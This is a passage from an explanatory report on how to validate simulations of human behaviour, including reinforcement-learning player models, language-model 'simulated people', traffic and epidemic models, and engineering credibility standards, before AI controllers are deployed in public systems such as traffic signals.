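*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) describes a later game in which a bad decision could ruin every round that followed. Each group starts with a pool of 200 units. In each round, the policy hands out units from the pool to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, but the pool can never exceed 200, and once empty it stays empty. If the policy hands out the whole pool, players must return about 71 per cent of it (1/1.4) to keep it from shrinking.

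The team fitted simulated players to 537 games and trained a policy to maximise the total that players kept over 40 rounds. Then 160 new groups played, 40 under each policy in the table.

| Policy | Pool lasted 40 rounds | Pool lasted and all four players still took part |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
| In proportion to what each player last returned | 60% | 0% |
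| Trained policy | 65% | 55% |

Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in later rounds and so could never rejoin. The trained policy usually shut such players out for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. Players under the trained policy kept about 150 per cent more than those under the proportional rule, which was the best of the alternatives, and the amounts they kept were more equal.

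The outcomes of the real games closely overlapped with those of the simulated ones. A controller's simulator also has to predict correctly how policies missing from its data will perform, which is a harder test. To try this, Koster and colleagues used what they had learned from the trained policy to write a simple rule that shares equally only when the pool is nearly full. With 190 units in the pool, it divides about a third of them equally and the rest in proportion to past returns. With 180, it divides only a tenth equally. The simulated players had not been trained on data from this rule, but simulations with them correctly predicted that it would do about as well as the trained policy.

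The simulation did not cover how people would feel about the policies. Players rated the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play under it again, even when a retrained AI policy earned them more. This may be partly because the instructions explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the AI policy's aim, which was to make everyone as much money as possible. A city would face the same difficulty if it could not explain how its controller worked.

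### Taxes for simulated workers

*The AI Economist* (2020), by Zheng and colleagues, trained its simulated people without human data. Workers in a small simulated economy use reinforcement learning to do as well as they can after tax, while a simulated government learns which tax rates produce the best result for society. Training is unstable because each side's problem changes whenever the other learns. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the workers therefore train under random taxes before the government starts learning.

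The later paper, *The AI Economist* (2021), reports that the method found the optimal tax in a simulated one-step economy where the optimum is known from theory. In more complex simulations, it improved both total welfare and the trade-off between equality and productivity compared with the baselines, even though the simulated workers learned to game the tax system.

The results were less clear-cut in the human study, which was run with workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. The AI tax achieved a trade-off between equality and productivity similar to that of the Saez framework, a standard method in tax theory. It still did better on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

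The survey also points out that the ranking of tax policies holds only if people don't respond in ways the simulation leaves out. Real taxpayers can move abroad or work for cash. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up to the tax work, states that the researchers do not endorse using their simulated policies for actual policymaking.

### What a half-hour game leaves out

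These games were nearly closed systems in Oreskes and colleagues' sense. The experimenters wrote all the rules, and players could choose only how much to give, whereas Illinois students could go to a party after testing positive.

The modellers also had far better data than a city would. They could run hundreds of games under random rules, hand-written rules and prototypes of the AI policy, so their simulated players learned how people respond to many policies, whereas a city usually has records from only one. The simulation lemma suggests that predictions are most reliable for policies close to those that produced the data, and the modellers could keep collecting data under policies closer to the one they wanted to test.

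The team also simplified the pool game by excluding the games that a player left, about one in ten, from training and analysis. A city can't exclude the people who quit, such as the car owners who dropped out of managed charging in Alberta.

The players were also paid strangers who could not talk to each other and who finished within about half an hour, whereas commuters have years to adjust and can complain to the council. In simulation, the pool lasted an average of 271 rounds under the trained policy, but the real games stopped at 40. To check for learning, Koster and colleagues had other groups play three shorter games in a row. Players kept more from game to game under the retrained policy and less under the proportional rule. This is encouraging for the AI policy, but it also means behaviour was still changing after the first game.

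In the 2022 paper, Koster and colleagues call their approach a research method, not a recipe for putting AI in charge of public policy. But the experiments show that simulated people can be good enough to train on when researchers have plenty of data about how people respond to many policies.

### Language models in place of people

Few cities can collect such data, so some researchers use existing large language models to simulate people. They describe a person and a situation in a prompt, and the model writes what that person would do.

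*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which several such agents interact. The main evidence was subjective in 22 of them, including 15 that had no other kind. Researchers, paid online workers or another language model judged whether the agents seemed believable, or researchers argued that the results resembled familiar social patterns. About half the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence. One person classified the studies, so the counts could be slightly off.

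Plausible behaviour is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate, because language models are trained to produce plausible text. A model can write a convincing complaint from a commuter about a new toll and still be wrong about what share of commuters would pay it. Larooij and Törnberg object that many studies test the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how an algorithm changes what people share on social media, realistic-sounding posts do little to validate it. Using a language model to judge plausibility is also circular, and such models tend to favour their own output.

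Mistakes are also harder to trace in simulations that use language-model agents than in older agent-based models. The Illinois team could rerun its model with lower compliance because compliance was a number in the program. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) notes that how a language-model agent decides is encoded in the model's weights, where nobody can inspect it.

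Cost is a smaller obstacle. Larooij and Törnberg consider 100 agents with ten interactions each per step, which comes to about five cents a step at mid-2025 prices, and prices have fallen since. Kompella and colleagues trained their lockdown controller for about a million steps, which would cost about $50,000 with 100 such agents at the mid-2025 rate.

### Answers from memory

A language model may also reproduce results from its training data. One of the reviewed studies simulated an epidemic, and its agents stayed at home and quarantined much as people did during COVID-19. But text from the pandemic contains many descriptions of that behavior, so if a model was trained on it, the match can't show that the agents would respond as people would to a rule nobody has tried. Larooij and Törnberg call this data leakage and consider it a serious risk whenever researchers validate a simulation against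 well-known findings.

Researchers can reduce the risk by testing a model on results that came out after its training data ended, or on answers that were never published.

### Checking simulated people against the originals

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used unpublished answers from 1,052 Americans in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours. Participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the questions, games and experiments, because people do not always answer the same question in the same way.

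In a 2026 revision of the paper, participants gave the same survey answer as before 79.5 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, given a person's interview and other survey answers, picked that person's answer 72.8 per cent of the time. This accuracy depended on the interviews and surveys. With only demographic facts such as age and gender, the model scored 60.4 per cent, barely above the 59.3 per cent achieved by always choosing the most common answer. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), an earlier and larger test of such "digital twins", had less favourable results, with an average correlation of only 0.20 between the twins' answers and the real people's.

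The simulations predicted people's choices in the economic games poorly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed ones were off by an average of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for guessing the average choice and 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt. The simulated people were too rational and chose closer to whatever earned the most money. The policy that lost in the vote-winning experiment had been trained on players with a similar flaw. One of the games was about contributing to a common fund, and networks fitted to thousands of plays had worked well in a similar game, so a long interview about someone's life seems to be a poor substitute for watching people play.

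### Too little variation

Park and colleagues also found that simulated people differ too little from one another. With demographic prompts, the standard deviation of their survey answers was 70 per cent of that of real people's answers. Adding interviews and surveys raised it to 87 per cent. Smith (2026) found a related problem in a test for the Pew Research Center, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. The simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

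The spread of simulated behaviour matters for a controller because a minority of people often causes the trouble. Suppose a household overrides its thermostat when a utility raises the temperature by more than the household can tolerate, and that tolerances are normally distributed with a mean of 5°F and a standard deviation of 2°F. A rise of 2°F then leads 6.7 per cent of households to override. If the simulated households have the right average but only 70 per cent of the spread, the simulation predicts 1.6 per cent, about a quarter of the true number. With 87 per cent of the spread, it predicts 4.2 per cent.

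### The best evidence for language models

A controller's designer needs to know how people will respond to a change, rather than what they think now. Language models have had some success at predicting such responses. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, which matched or exceeded the accuracy of human forecasters. The review *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that GPT-4 also succeeded on unpublished experiments, which it could not have memorised.

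Survey experiments mostly measure what people say, while field experiments measure what they do. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78 per cent accuracy in predicting the results of 276 field experiments from the economics literature. Accuracy was lower for studies involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. Since the studies were published, some of the accuracy could come from the models having memorised the results.

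The strongest evidence comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, in which Vivalt (2026) gave recent models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked them to predict the size of each effect. All the results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a guess based on the average effect in the other papers. Its mean squared error was about half that of always predicting no effect. The models' ranges were also reasonable, with roughly 80 per cent of results falling inside the 80 per cent intervals for five of the six models.

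A forecast this accurate would have helped the Californian utility that offered customers $40 a month to join managed charging, which raised enrolment from 1.0 per cent to only 4.6. For a yes-or-no outcome with a 1 per cent baseline, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about half a percentage point, so the utility would have known in advance that very few customers would join. The error might have been larger in this case, because the payment had a bigger effect in standard deviations than most of the treatments in Vivalt's sample.

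But Vivalt's models forecast each effect directly, without simulating individual people. The method also worked better for studies with longer descriptions, and the sample contains only studies with fairly detailed plans. The results support using a language model to predict the outcome of a planned programme, but they are much weaker evidence that a controller can safely train on a simulated town whose residents are language models.

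### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Making simulated people more realistic can make their responses to a new intervention less accurate. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) simulated 59,508 participants in a climate experiment that tested 11 interventions in 62 countries. The simulated answers were almost as close to individuals' real answers as the predictions of ordinary regressions fitted to human data. But the simulation's estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 percentage points, twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the correlation between the accuracy of the answers and the accuracy of the estimated effects was only 0.10.

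Li and Ji then chose the best prompt using only data from people who had received no intervention, the same kind of data a city has before it switches on a controller. The chosen prompt, which included examples of answers from similar people, made the simulated answers more accurate but worsened the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. In the worst case, the error for climate-friendly action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. The simulations also linked people's actions too closely to their beliefs. The correlation between the two was 0.39 in one model's simulation, compared with 0.11 among the real participants. A traffic simulator with this flaw would overestimate how many drivers leave the car at home because they disapprove of congestion.

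These were small, older models, and newer ones may do better. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) also used models well behind the current best, but its experiment included training the model on a small pilot first, which a city could try. The study simulated the participants in two trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana.

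In the part of the Swedish trial held back for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on other vaccination trials and surveys estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o, with no extra training, estimated 4.2, which is closer to the published result for the whole trial than to the held-back result. Its training data could have included the publication, so the estimate may not be a real prediction.

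Training the models on a pilot with a fifth of the participants corrected their predictions of vaccination rates, but not of the treatments' effects. In the pilot, the payment happened to raise vaccination by only 1.6 percentage points, and the models trained on it predicted 1.6 to 2.8. Across both trials, the models' errors could not be distinguished from those of the pilot's own estimates or of a forecast that no treatment would have any effect. This is partly because the trials were too small to measure most effects precisely, so a model that had learned something useful might have gone unnoticed. The models could also make the trial's final estimates more precise, in Sweden by as much as adding 15 per cent more participants would have, but a simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines did nearly as well.

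All these tests concern an intervention that researchers choose once and do not change. A signal controller or a testing programme keeps changing what it does, and people respond both to it and to one another. Even if a language model predicts the first response well, its errors can build up over the following weeks, because each simulated reaction changes the situation for the next. Koster and colleagues checked their simulated players over 40 rounds with real people. The tests by Vivalt, by Li and Ji and by Batistoni and colleagues include no such check for language models.

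## Standards for validating models of social systems

Koster and colleagues could test their simulated players on new people in half an hour. A city judging a traffic or epidemic simulator usually has no such test, so it relies on published standards for building and checking models. Many are demanding, but most concern how well a model fits existing conditions, and few require evidence of how people will respond to a controller they have never encountered.

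### Concept, code and output

*Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) sets out a general framework. Conceptual validation means checking that the theories and assumptions behind a model are correct and reasonable for its purpose, for example that cars arrive at random. Verification covers the code, and operational validation covers the output. Modellers also have to check their data, because poor data are often why attempts at validation fail.

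Like Parker, Sargent judges a model by its purpose. He advises modellers to decide how accurate a model needs to be before they start building it, or very soon afterwards. At Illinois, that would have meant deciding how many cases above the forecast would change the university's plans.

Some of the tests are simple. In an extreme-condition test, the modeller tries unlikely inputs and checks that the output still makes sense; for example, a junction with no arrivals should have no queue. In a face-validity test, people who know the system say whether the model's behaviour looks reasonable.

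An inadequate model can pass a statistical test simply because there is too little data to reveal its error. Suppose a simulator predicts an average journey of 17 minutes, the true average is 18.5, and the city can accept an error of one minute. Daily averages vary with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. An analyst compares the prediction with five days of measurements and rejects the model only if the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level. The model then passes about 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent if the analyst uses 30 days of measurements.

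Sargent calls the chance of accepting an invalid model the model user's risk and says it must be kept small. One way is to accept the model only if the whole confidence interval for its error lies within the agreed limit. A model tested on too little data then fails because the interval is too wide. Sargent also prefers that the model's users or an independent team decide whether it is valid, and thinks an independent team works best when it checks each stage during development.

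The framework's main limit is that it needs a system somebody can observe. Sargent writes that modellers usually can't have very high confidence in a model without data on how the real system behaves under several sets of conditions. When they lack those data, they have to explore the model's output and compare it with other models. A city has no such data for traffic under a controller it has never switched on, because all its records describe the old signals. Comparison with another model is a weak substitute, as the disagreements between the two traffic simulators in Al Rafi and colleagues' benchmark showed.

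### A description that others can rebuild

Checking a model's assumptions requires knowing what they are. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reports that researchers who tried to replicate older agent-based models almost never succeeded, and that software bugs had produced some published findings.

The ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details) is a standard format for describing such models in plain English. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, list its seven elements:

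1. the model's purpose and the patterns by which to judge it
2. the entities in the model, their variables and the scales of space and time
3. the processes and the order in which they happen
4. the design concepts
5. the starting conditions
6. the input data
7. the submodels, in full detail

A description of a typical model takes five to ten pages and should, in principle, allow someone else to rebuild the model. Grimm and colleagues urge modellers to describe what the program does instead of what they think the model does, because a modeller's mental picture is always incomplete.

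The design concepts are the most useful part for a controller of people, because there the modellers state which behaviour they impose through fixed rules and which arises from the agents' own decisions. In the Illinois model, a fixed rule made infected students isolate. A description in this format would have let a reader notice that rule before the students arrived.

A completely described model can still rest on false assumptions. An extension of ODD for human decision-making, for example, documents the decision rules but doesn't test them. Grimm and colleagues also acknowledge that many descriptions are incomplete. Long ones often appear in a journal's supplementary material, where reviewers may read them less carefully.

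### Two rules that fit the same past

Even a fully documented model can fit the records for the wrong reason, because different rules of behaviour can lead to the same observed outcome, which modellers call equifinality.

Suppose 1,000 cars an hour cross a town. The main road takes 10 + q/100 minutes, where q is the number of cars per hour that use it. A bypass with plenty of room always takes 16 minutes. Detectors count 600 cars an hour on the main road and 400 on the bypass, so every trip takes 16 minutes.

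In the habit model, 600 drivers always use the main road and 400 always use the bypass. In the switching model, drivers move to whichever road is faster until both take equally long. Both models reproduce the counts and the travel times exactly.

A new signal controller then changes the travel time on the main road to 10 + q/150 minutes.

| | Habit model | Switching model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars per hour on the main road, before | 600 | 600 |
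| Cars per hour on the main road, after | 600 | 900 |
| Minutes on the main road, before | 16 | 16 |
| Minutes on the main road, after | 14 | 16 |

In the habit model, drivers on the main road save two minutes each. In the switching model, drivers move from the bypass to the main road until it is as slow as before, so nobody saves any time and people who live beside the main road get 50 per cent more traffic. More records from ordinary days would not help the city choose between the models, because both fit every such day.

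The remedy proposed in *Beyond Corroboration* is to look for unexpected patterns as well as the familiar ones.

### Several patterns at once

Ecologists have developed a related method, pattern-oriented modelling, in which a model must reproduce several patterns at different scales at once. *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* uses the example of small mammals whose numbers rise and fall in cycles. The cycle alone usually doesn't identify its cause, so modellers also need to know, for instance, how the cycles change with weather, latitude and type of predator.

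*Three questions to ask before using model outputs for decision support* adds that modellers should be able to show that a wrong assumption makes the model reproduce important patterns badly. This condition is easy to apply. In the town with the bypass, replacing the habit rule with the switching rule does not change the fit, so the records from ordinary days do not favour either rule.

Records from a period of roadworks would be more useful. Suppose the works change the travel time on the main road to 10 + q/50 minutes, where q is the number of cars using it. The habit model predicts 600 cars and a 22-minute trip, while the switching model predicts 300 cars and a 16-minute trip. If the detectors count 450 cars, both models are wrong, and the town probably has some drivers of each kind.

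Even this doesn't settle what the new controller will do. The roadworks show how many drivers leave the main road when it gets slower, but not how many bypass drivers would switch to it if it got faster. The two groups may choose their routes for different reasons. Pattern-oriented modelling can therefore test people's response only if one of the patterns comes from a change similar to the planned one.

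### Problems of calibration

Modellers who lack a revealing pattern often turn to calibration. Some set each parameter from direct measurements, some keep every combination of parameters that reproduces a list of known facts, and others tune the model to the detailed history of one case. *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) describes the preceding decade's advances in methods as substantial, but better methods can't remove the problems that come from the data.

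An agent-based model may have so many adjustable parameters that it can fit almost any historical data. When calibrating, modellers also tend to focus on whatever is easy to measure. A city has millions of vehicle counts but hardly any data on why people choose one road over another, so the modeller is likely to refine the traffic flow and guess the rest.

Modelers can run a simulated epidemic 1,000 times with different random events and get a wide range of outcomes, but a city has only one real epidemic to compare them with. If the real curve lies near the middle of the range, the model may be good, or a bad model may have happened to match an unusual epidemic.

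A city can sometimes make a decision without solving these problems or identifying the one true model. It can keep every model that fits the records and check whether they all support the same choice. In the town with the bypass, both models predict that the controller won't make the main road slower, so a city worried only about that could go ahead. Their predictions differ on whether it saves any time, so a city buying it for that reason needs more evidence.

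This method protects a city only against possibilities that someone has included in the model. Cornell chose its testing plan in much this way, but every version of its model assumed that infected students would isolate.

### Thresholds for traffic models

Traffic engineers have numerical standards. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling* (2026) recommends comparing modelled flows with counts by means of the GEH statistic,

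GEH = √(2(M − C)²/(M + C)),

where M is the modelled flow and C the counted flow, both in vehicles per hour. If the model has 1,100 vehicles and the detectors counted 1,000, the GEH is √(2 × 100²/2,100), or about 3.1. The guideline is a GEH below 5 in more than 85 per cent of cases, so this road passes.

The formula combines absolute and percentage error, and the percentage it tolerates shrinks as roads get busier.

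| Counted flow per hour | Highest modelled flow with a GEH below 5 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 156 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 1,164 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 10,506 | 5% |

The British guidance also accepts a modelled flow under a simpler rule, which allows an error of 100 vehicles an hour where the observed flow is below 700, 15 per cent between 700 and 2,700, and 400 vehicles an hour above that. A residential street with 100 cars an hour could therefore pass with 190 in the model. That pass would be of little use to someone worried that a new controller will send traffic down the street.

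Other places use different limits. In Texas, TxDOT's *13.5.2 Acceptability Criteria* requires a GEH below 3 on every segment of a state road in the calibration area, and below 5 on at least 85 per cent of applicable local segments. In Australia, ATAP's *Appendix C Reference (Base) model validation criteria* suggests a tolerance of about 20 per cent for hourly flows on individual roads. A model with 1,100 vehicles on a road that carries 1,000 would pass in Britain and Australia but narrowly fail on a Texan state road. Differences in real traffic don't explain this, so the limits are largely conventions.

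American guidance has moved away from fixed limits. The US highway agency says readers had mistaken illustrative examples in its earlier guidelines for official criteria (FHWA, 2019). The new edition, Noblis' *TAT Volume III* (2019), is meant to replace subjective criteria with statistical ones derived from observed data. It also encourages engineers to simulate varied travel conditions instead of one "average" day, and to reproduce how bottlenecks form and clear.

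The Department for Transport's guidance says that a model that meets its thresholds may be unfit for a particular purpose, and one that misses them may still be usable, so validation reports should not claim that a model is fit because it passed. Modellers often adjust their estimates of how many people travel between each pair of places until the modelled flows match the traffic counts. The guidance says that they must not make significant changes just to meet the thresholds, and should report a worse fit instead. This rule addresses the "forced empirical adequacy" that Oreskes and colleagues criticised.

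### What matching counts leave out

In the town with the bypass, the habit model and the switching model each have a GEH of 0 on both roads, so the statistic can't show whether a controller saves two minutes or nothing.

A simulator can also match traffic counts while getting the size of a queue wrong. Suppose a signal lets 1,000 cars an hour through. A detector beyond the stop line counts 1,000 an hour whether 1,020 or 1,100 arrive, so a simulator that assumes either number has a GEH of 0 there. If a new controller lets 1,060 through, the queue disappears in the simulator with 1,020 arrivals but keeps growing by 40 cars an hour in the one with 1,100. Comparing simulated and measured journey times would reveal the difference, and the British guidance requires modellers to do that too.

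Its main advice concerns models of average conditions over a period, often an hour, but a learned controller may act every few seconds. A simulator can have the right hourly flow but the wrong pattern of arrivals within each minute, and that pattern determines how much a responsive signal can improve on a fixed one.

A simulator of a single junction usually takes arriving traffic as given, so its drivers can't choose another road. The Department for Transport tells modellers who build such standalone models to find a way to account for wider rerouting. In its companion guidance on travel demand, it also asks them to check that simulated traffic responds to fuel prices about as much as real traffic does. Few other standards include a test of behaviour like this. But drivers who make fewer trips when fuel prices rise may not make more trips when one junction gets faster.

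### Evidence scaled to the consequences of error

Engineers in medicine, spaceflight and vehicle safety have developed standards that require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. A fixed threshold would instead require the same evidence for a simulator of one junction as for a simulator of a national lockdown.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the V&V 40 standard in 2018 for computer models of medical devices. Users first write down the question they want to answer and the exact role of the model in answering it. They then rate how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. These two ratings determine the model risk, and a higher risk calls for more rigorous verification and validation.

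The US Food and Drug Administration adopted the same approach in guidance on medical devices that it finalised in November 2023. The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models. Under it, a manufacturer can't present a good fit to calibration data as validation against independent data.

When a city uses a simulator to choose a signal plan for a one-week trial, with engineers ready to restore the old plan, a mistake delays some drivers by a few minutes. A mistake could kill many people if a government uses a simulator as its only evidence for when to impose a lockdown. Under this approach, the government needs much better evidence than the city, or it has to give the simulator less influence. Reducing the simulator's influence is often easier, for example by collecting field data that could override the simulation, as Greece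 did with its border tests.

NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, grew out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. NASA first issued the full standard in 2008 and released revision B in 2024. Engineers rate a model separately on factors such as validation, the quality of the input data and the robustness of the results. In the 2008 version, the highest level of validation required agreement with real-world data. A simulation of an untried controller can't reach that level, even if it reproduces the old system well, because there are no real-world data on the new controller. The separate ratings let decision-makers see this gap.

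United Nations vehicle regulations contain similar rules. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, lets manufacturers use simulation for scenarios that are hard to stage on a test track. They must show that the tool is valid for that scenario and that its results agree with physical tests. Regulation 171, which came into force in 2024 and covers driver-assistance systems, has an annex on the credibility of simulations. It lists five properties to assess: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose.

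Track tests can show whether a simulated car brakes like the real one, but they are less informative about other drivers, because the other road users in these tests are often dummies or follow a script. On the Nashville freeway, the fuel saving depended on how often ordinary drivers cut into the gaps and how closely they followed. A manufacturer could thoroughly validate a car's brakes, sensors and software and still know little about how those drivers would behave.

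These standards suit public controllers better than a single pass mark would, because they require someone to state what could go wrong and how bad it would be. But they don't set out how to test people's response to a controller, so an applicant who defines the question as "Does the simulator reproduce current traffic?" can meet a demanding standard of evidence without testing how drivers would respond to the controller.

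### The standards applied to CovidSim

In March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London used CovidSim, an agent-based epidemic model, to forecast about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if there were no control measures and people did not change their behaviour. The British government relied partly on the model when it moved towards a lockdown. In the terms of V&V 40, the model had considerable influence on the decision, and an error could have had very serious consequences.

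Imperial's code fell short of the usual documentation standards. Ferguson said it consisted of thousands of undocumented lines that he had written more than 13 years earlier to model influenza. Imperial later tidied up the code with help from outside software engineers and released it. Critics found that the program could give different results when run twice with the same random seed, the number that is supposed to make a simulation repeatable. Some concluded that governments should disregard the model.

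That criticism identified a fault in verification, but it didn't show that the forecast was wrong. The team averaged over many runs, and an irregularity matters only if it shifts the average enough to change the decision. Stephen Eglen, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the public code later that spring and got results close to those in Imperial's report. His rerun made it very unlikely that a coding accident on one computer had produced the headline figures. It didn't show that the model represented the epidemic correctly, because a program with a false assumption will give the same false result whoever runs it.

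Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) examined CovidSim's assumptions in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*. They identified the 19 of its 940 parameters that affected the output most. The model magnified uncertainty about these inputs by up to 300 per cent. A forecast from a single set of values therefore looked more precise than it was, even if each value was a reasonable estimate.

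They also compared the resulting range of forecasts with the recorded deaths and found a substantial bias. Uncertainty about the parameters did not fully explain it, so they concluded that modellers also have to consider errors in the model's structure and in the scenarios it simulates. This bias is a more serious problem than the differences between repeated runs, because averaging the runs cannot correct it.

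Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) also reran CovidSim, for *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, and got a more favourable result. They found that the model would have forecast the first wave well with a reproduction number of about 3.5, rather than the 2.4 used in Imperial's main scenarios. So the model's structure may have been adequate for that period, and one poorly known number may have caused much of the error. But choosing 3.5 after seeing the deaths is calibration, and other changes to the model might have fit the data equally well.

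None of these checks tested how people would respond to the rules. The March report assumed, for example, that 70 per cent of households would comply with the isolation of people with symptoms, and 50 per cent with the quarantine of whole households. Reviewers can verify that the code applies these percentages, reproduce the output and vary the numbers, but only evidence about people's behaviour can show whether the percentages are right. The forecast of 510,000 deaths is even harder to check because it assumes that nobody reacts to a deadly epidemic, a situation that the report called unlikely and that never occurred.

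### Predicting an intervention in advance

The strongest test available before deployment is to predict the effect of a real change without knowing the result. Sargent calls this predictive validation and notes that the data can come from normal operation or from a field test. The modellers freeze the code, then write down a forecast, its range and the result that would count as failure. The city then makes the change and measures what happens. If the change has already happened, somebody else has to keep the result from the modellers until they have recorded their forecast and failure criterion.

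An ecological model has had a similar test, though without the secrecy. *Modelling Skylarks (Alauda arvensis) to Predict Impacts of Changes in Land Management* simulated a field in which skylarks could use "scrapes", small bare patches in the crop. In 1991, without scrapes, the model and the real field both had five pairs. Over the next four years, with scrapes, the real field had 8, 17, 17 and 13 pairs, an average of 13.75. The model's average was 12.1, so it reproduced about four-fifths of the increase.

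That is much better than predicting no change, and it concerns how animals respond to an intervention. However, the simulated number in a given year ranged from 10 to 15, and the real number fell outside that range in three of the four years. The model predicted the average effect better than the variation from year to year. The counts were also old enough for the modellers to have seen them, so the match is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded in advance would be.

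The town with the bypass could lengthen the green light on its main road for a few months, which would change the road's travel time to 10 + q/120 minutes, where q is the number of cars per hour. The habit model predicts 600 cars an hour and a 15-minute trip, while the switching model predicts 720 cars and a 16-minute trip. The town could then tell from a traffic count whether drivers switch to the main road, which it could not tell from the roadworks.

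The city should calculate the tolerance for forecast error from the decision it faces, because the forecast has to be accurate enough for the engineers to tell a useful controller from a useless one. The usual traffic threshold, a GEH below 5, is too loose for this. If the detectors count 720 cars, the habit model's forecast of 600 has a GEH of 4.7 and passes, although the model missed the entire response.

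### Whether a good prediction carries over

A model can predict one change correctly and still fail on the next. Suppose drivers in the town do switch, but make only 5 per cent of the remaining adjustment each week. Four weeks after the green is lengthened, the main road carries 622 cars an hour, close to the habit model's forecast. After a year it carries 712. A city that stopped counting after a month would accept the wrong model and expect the time saving to last.

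A model can also pass a test by luck. If ten teams submit forecasts and each has a 10 per cent chance of landing within the tolerance by accident, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. One success from a large field of models therefore proves little. The chance of an accidental pass falls quickly if the same model has to predict several different changes.

The hardest objection to answer is the Lucas critique, which holds that people change their behavior when policy changes. A model that correctly forecasts how drivers respond to a longer green light hasn't been shown to predict how they would respond to a learned controller. The longer green stays the same from day to day, whereas the controller may change with every retraining, and navigation apps may learn to exploit it.

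A simulator's failure to predict the effects of one change generalizes to other changes more reliably than a success does. If a simulator can't predict what drivers do when a green light gets ten seconds longer, a city has good reason to distrust its forecast for a controller that changes every light in the centre. A successful prediction supports the simulator only for changes of a similar kind, size and duration. The city can widen that range by making trial changes that vary in these respects and forecasting the effects of each in advance, but it can't test the forecast for a controller's second year before switching the controller on.

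## What each stage of a rollout must show

Suppose a city has a learned signal controller for 40 junctions, and its simulator predicts that travel times will fall by 5 per cent. The city can introduce the controller in stages, so that early tests catch faults before they affect many people. The conditions in the last two columns of this table are examples. The city should set its own conditions before each stage begins, and make them stricter where a mistake would do more harm, as the credibility standards for medical and space models do.

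| Stage | Can reveal | Cannot reveal | Go on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Software faults, forbidden requests | How traffic would have reacted to other decisions | A year of records produces no forbidden request | The controller fails on ordinary gaps in the data |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Delays, lost commands, a faulty fallback | Problems with street sensors or drivers | Every deliberate fault leads back to the old plan | Conflicting greens or a stuck light appear |
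| Shadow mode | Sensor faults, unfamiliar traffic | Any effect on traffic or behaviour | A month of live data produces only sensible requests | Traffic often falls outside the range used in training |
| One supervised site | Large effects on real traffic | Rare accidents, citywide effects | Journeys are no slower and no group loses much | A safety event or rollback trigger occurs |
| Randomised multi-site trial | Average effect, spillovers, some adaptation | Later years, effects above the shares tested | The whole confidence interval lies above the smallest useful saving | Losses to a group or a neighbouring area pass the agreed limit |
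| Wide deployment | Effects at full coverage, slow adaptation | What would have happened without it, unless some areas wait | The saving stays within the forecast range | The saving disappears or a trigger occurs |

### Tests without the public

In a replay, engineers feed the controller old detector records and log what it would have requested. This shows whether the software handles missing data or a detector stuck on "occupied", but not how well the controller would have performed. If the old plan kept the main road green until 8:00:30 and the controller would have switched at 8:00:10, the queues recorded after 8:00:10 are not the ones the controller would have faced. The Greek border records were more useful because Eva chose travellers partly at random, which let researchers estimate what other rules would have found. Records from a fixed signal plan don't allow such estimates because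 they include no alternative timings.

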